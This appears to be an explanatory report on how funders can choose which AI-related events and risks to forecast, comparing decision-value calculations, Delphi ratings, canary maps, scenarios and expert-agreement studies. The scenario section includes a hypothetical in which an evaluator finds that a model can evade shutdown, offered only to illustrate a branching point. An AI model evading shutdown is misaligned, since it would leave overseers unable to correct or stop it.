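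But there is no single correct ranking by broad usefulness. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision only if the second amounts to a garbled copy of the first. A full safety evaluation is therefore at least as useful as its one-page summary. Neither a safety evaluation nor a vote on a law is a garbled copy of the other, so each will be more useful for some decisions. Any score that ranks them must give some decisions more weight than others, even if nobody has stated the weights.

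A funder can still include future decisions in the calculation when it is uncertain about them. If it thinks the vaccine option has a 50% chance of being available, the average values are 0.25 points for learning the pace and 0.05 for learning about the incident. A foundation could do the same with the five or ten choices it is most likely to face, trying several plausible sets of benefits for each. Events that would change none of those choices might still be worth following as a precaution, but the foundation would have much less reason to pay for early answers about them.

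## Expert judgment as the alternative, and a comparison of the methods

A foundation that can't estimate what each of its options would achieve can still ask experts what matters most. The experts answer with ratings, maps or stories instead of a probability for every event. This usually takes less time and lets experts use knowledge they would struggle to put into numbers, but it also makes their answers harder to interpret and check.

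### Delphi rounds and ratings

The *Delphi method* polls experts in rounds. Participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to whoever has the highest status.

In an early example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a version of this method to decide what researchers who forecast AI should work on. The team invited 32 experts, mostly in economics or forecasting, and 15 replied with questions and methods in their own words. Four facilitators merged the duplicates and grouped the rest. Twelve of the participants then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

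Participants rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62, and how to use forecasts to inform decision makers as the second most important, at 4.54. Only eight people rated the importance of each question, so a one-point change in one person's rating could have reversed the order. Multiplying importance by feasibility would change the ranking more, because the question about decision makers scored only 3.34 for feasibility and would drop out of the top five. The participants also gave forecasting tournaments the third-lowest importance of 29 methods, although tournaments later led to much of the work on indicator events.

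A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), recruited 272 researchers, policy advisers and other specialists, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, participants with relevant expertise divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Participants did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" ones.

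| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | **3.49** | **21.5%** | **12%** |
| Competition between developers or states | **3.49** | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | **3.49** | 21.0% | **12%** |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

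The top five have nearly equal severity scores, and the order differed on other questions. When everyone chose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask how tractable each risk is. The two scenarios give some indication of this, since precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half and from dangerous capabilities by slightly less than half. But the instructions described the precautions in a single sentence, so participants may have imagined quite different policies. The 2025 *Expert Survey* is closer to what a research funder needs because it multiplied importance by tractability.

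A *policy Delphi* is a version of the Delphi method designed to bring out opposing views rather than produce a ranking. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one in which 29 European experts discussed tensions in the EU's governance of AI. Such a discussion helps a government see what it would have to trade off, but doesn't show which problem to tackle first.

### Canaries

Ratings treat each development separately. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose looking at how developments depend on one another. Experts list milestones on the way to some important event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. The "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, are the milestones that unlock many others or lie on the only route to an important one. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), an earlier paper, gave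 research prioritization as one of the method's purposes.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields named the main obstacles to AI that performs like an average adult on economically relevant tasks. They drew the arrows themselves and found three candidate canaries:

- representations that separate a scene or sentence into parts and let a system attach symbols to them;
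- flexible memory, which lets a system store, retrieve and update what it knows;
- the ability to reason about things it can't observe directly, such as intentions.

Counting arrows has the same weakness as counting steps in a risk model, because the result depends on how finely people divide the milestones. Flexible memory has four outgoing arrows. Two lead to "continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data", which are so similar that another group might have merged them and counted three. The count also doesn't include probability. A milestone that everyone expects next year could have the most arrows, yet people would learn almost nothing from its arrival.

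The bigger problem is that none of the three canaries is defined as an event that can be dated, with a test for whether it has happened. On the map, the first canary underpins grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems now write fluently and solve famous open problems in mathematics, so if the map is right, the first canary has already occurred, but nobody can say when because nobody defined what would count as reaching it.

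Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype and say that only trials can show how accurate it is. They would rather monitor too many canaries than miss one. They also warn that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them faster. People must choose the final event before they use the method, so it can't show a government whether to worry more about election manipulation or job losses.

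### Scenarios with branching points

Scenario planning, as described in the *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), means describing possible future events concretely to inform decisions. A small group of writers typically starts from the present and works forward event by event. When a decision or an uncertain event could lead the story in different directions, they write a continuation for each. The importance of such a *branching point* depends on how different the endings are.

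Suppose an evaluator reports that a model can evade shutdown. In one continuation of the story, the government halts the training of larger models within a month. In the other, it waits for a second opinion while a rival company releases a similar model. The branching point is the government's response. The story shows who has to decide and roughly how long they have, which a list of events ranked by information gain does not.

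Scenarios have no standard panel and produce no ranked list. Their detail also makes them seem more likely than they are. A story with ten steps that each have an 80% chance has only an 11% chance of coming true as written. Gruetzemacher's participants gave scenario analysis a middling 3.59 for importance. They rated identifying the most plausible paths to transformative AI as more important (4.20), but doubted that this was feasible (2.83).

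### How good the judgment is

No one can yet compare a list of priorities with the long-run outcome, but researchers can check whether experts agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals in *TASTE*, while building a test of whether AI models can judge such proposals. A language model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research problems. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

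Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, with whom that researcher hadn't spoken. If one proposal really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability q, two researchers agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This formula turns agreement into a rough estimate of accuracy.

| Preferences compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy (q) |
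|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | no better than chance |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Final 92 pairs | **77%** | **87%** |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only on the 18% of preferences that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards, and it fell on the rest. Two people who discuss a problem may reach a view that others don't share.

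The 77% figure comes from pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best AI model tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. But choosing pairs this way removed most of the close calls, and a funder usually has to choose among several decent proposals.

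The researchers also worked quickly, spending about six minutes on each proposal alone and four discussing it. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so experts who agree could all be wrong.

A panel's pooled judgment can be useful even when each member's is weak. If 11 people each had a 62% chance of picking the better proposal, a majority vote would be right about 80% of the time. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for people who trained in the same programs and read the same papers.

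Asking for probabilities doesn't avoid the problem of unreliable judgments, as the superforecasters' inconsistent scores in the interview study showed.

### Three approaches to the same list

Suppose a foundation has ten possible events and five ways to spend its money. To rank the events by information gain, it needs 21 numbers: the overall probability of U, the probability of each event, and the probability of U if each event happens. It can then use the law of total probability to calculate the probability of U if each event doesn't happen. To calculate decision values, it needs 65 numbers: the average benefit of each option, the probability of each event, and the benefit of every option if each event happens. To rate the events by importance, it needs only ten numbers, one for each event.

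| | Probability shifts | Decision value | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Probabilities of U and of each event | Event probabilities and the benefits of each option | Ratings, maps of milestones or scenarios |
| Numbers for ten events | 21 | 65 with five options | 10 per rating scale |
| Effort | About 20 minutes per event for a careful human forecast, or about $8 for an AI one | Unknown for AI, with no full example | Often minutes per item, but days for a map or scenario |
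| Cause | Not unless the question describes an intervention | Yes, for the options | Maps and scenarios assert causes, but ratings usually don't |
| Tractability | No | Yes, through the benefits | Only if someone asks about it |
| Events nobody listed | No score | No score, and the same goes for unlisted options | Open questions and broad categories catch some |
| Possible checks | Compare forecasts with events, and later updates with predicted ones | Trials of the options, where possible | Agreement between experts, and any dated predictions |

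Learning about an event can have decision value even if the event itself causes nothing, though the foundation still needs to know what its spending would cause. In the earlier example, the funder couldn't change the pace of AI progress, but learning it was useful because it showed which work would help more. For the same reason, Coefficient Giving wants forecasts to be "action-guiding". It points out that a candidate's chance of winning an election could go from 45% to 60% without clear policy implications for most people.

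Expert judgment is better at covering events that nobody listed. Saeri's 24 categories came from a review of 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, and a category such as "dangerous capabilities" would cover many incidents that no question writer would think of. But a category that broad gives little guidance on what to watch for. Open interviews are a compromise, which is why the conditional-trees study began with them.

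People can also check some expert judgments against later events, but not an importance rating of 4.62. Saeri's panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030 without new precautions, and the other six at least 5%. Even if the risks are linked, these chances add up to an expected total of at least 2.1 risks reaching that level, though a single disaster could count under several. If none has reached it by 2030, the panel was probably too pessimistic, unless new precautions made the difference.

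None of these studies tested the three approaches against each other on the same decision, so it is unknown whether the extra numbers lead to better choices than a good panel would make without them.

### The dispute over forecasting's practical value

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued that quantitative forecasting hasn't earned its funding. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, have spent close to $100 million on it. The essay compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, because fans of both start with the tool and then look for problems to solve with it. Other charitable spending has produced visible results, such as fewer deaths from malaria and fewer hens in cages, but the writer knew of no comparable case in which forecasts had led to demonstrably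 better decisions.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a lot at stake in this argument. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a single grant to it of $10.08 million. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Institute's chief executive replied that its work had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as models improve, and had reached senior US national security officials, though most of the details are confidential.

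In the best public example, a finding that some indicator events were not pivotal may have changed a funding decision. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain their disagreements about AI's impact. According to the chief executive, this partly inspired Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better benchmarks. But Open Philanthropy was also funding the Institute's research, and even if the finding influenced the decision, it may not have improved it.

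Some readers made that last point more sharply. One argued that companies would have behaved the same way without the Institute, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made safety policies worse. The chief executive answered that the Institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. The chief executive also conceded that fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision makers' needs remains difficult, and compared the Institute to think tanks, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure.

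In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, however, someone who had worked on large AI forecasting surveys in 2025 and 2026 said the surveys were meant to show how fast AI was moving relative to expectations and to identify the most accurate forecasters, not to produce forecasts for important decisions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former UK Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting organization, criticizes the field's obsession with question wording. That criticism also applies to indicator events, since much of the work on them goes into defining them in measurable terms.

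In February 2026, Coefficient Giving, the main funder in this area, announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned from a recent call for proposals worth $8 million to $10 million. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for advanced AI, so forecasting projects now compete more directly with other work on AI risk for funding.

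Spending $100 million on forecasting would break even if it made $10 billion of other spending just 1% more effective. The critic distrusts this kind of calculation because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Another commenter, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, suggested measuring the percentage instead by tracking which parts of an organization's budget use forecasts and how much the forecasts change them. The commenter knew of no randomized trials but was working on one.

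Simulations like the strategy game described earlier could provide a faster test. Researchers could give several teams the same budget for buying information, have each team use a different method to choose what to learn, and compare how well the teams' decisions turn out.
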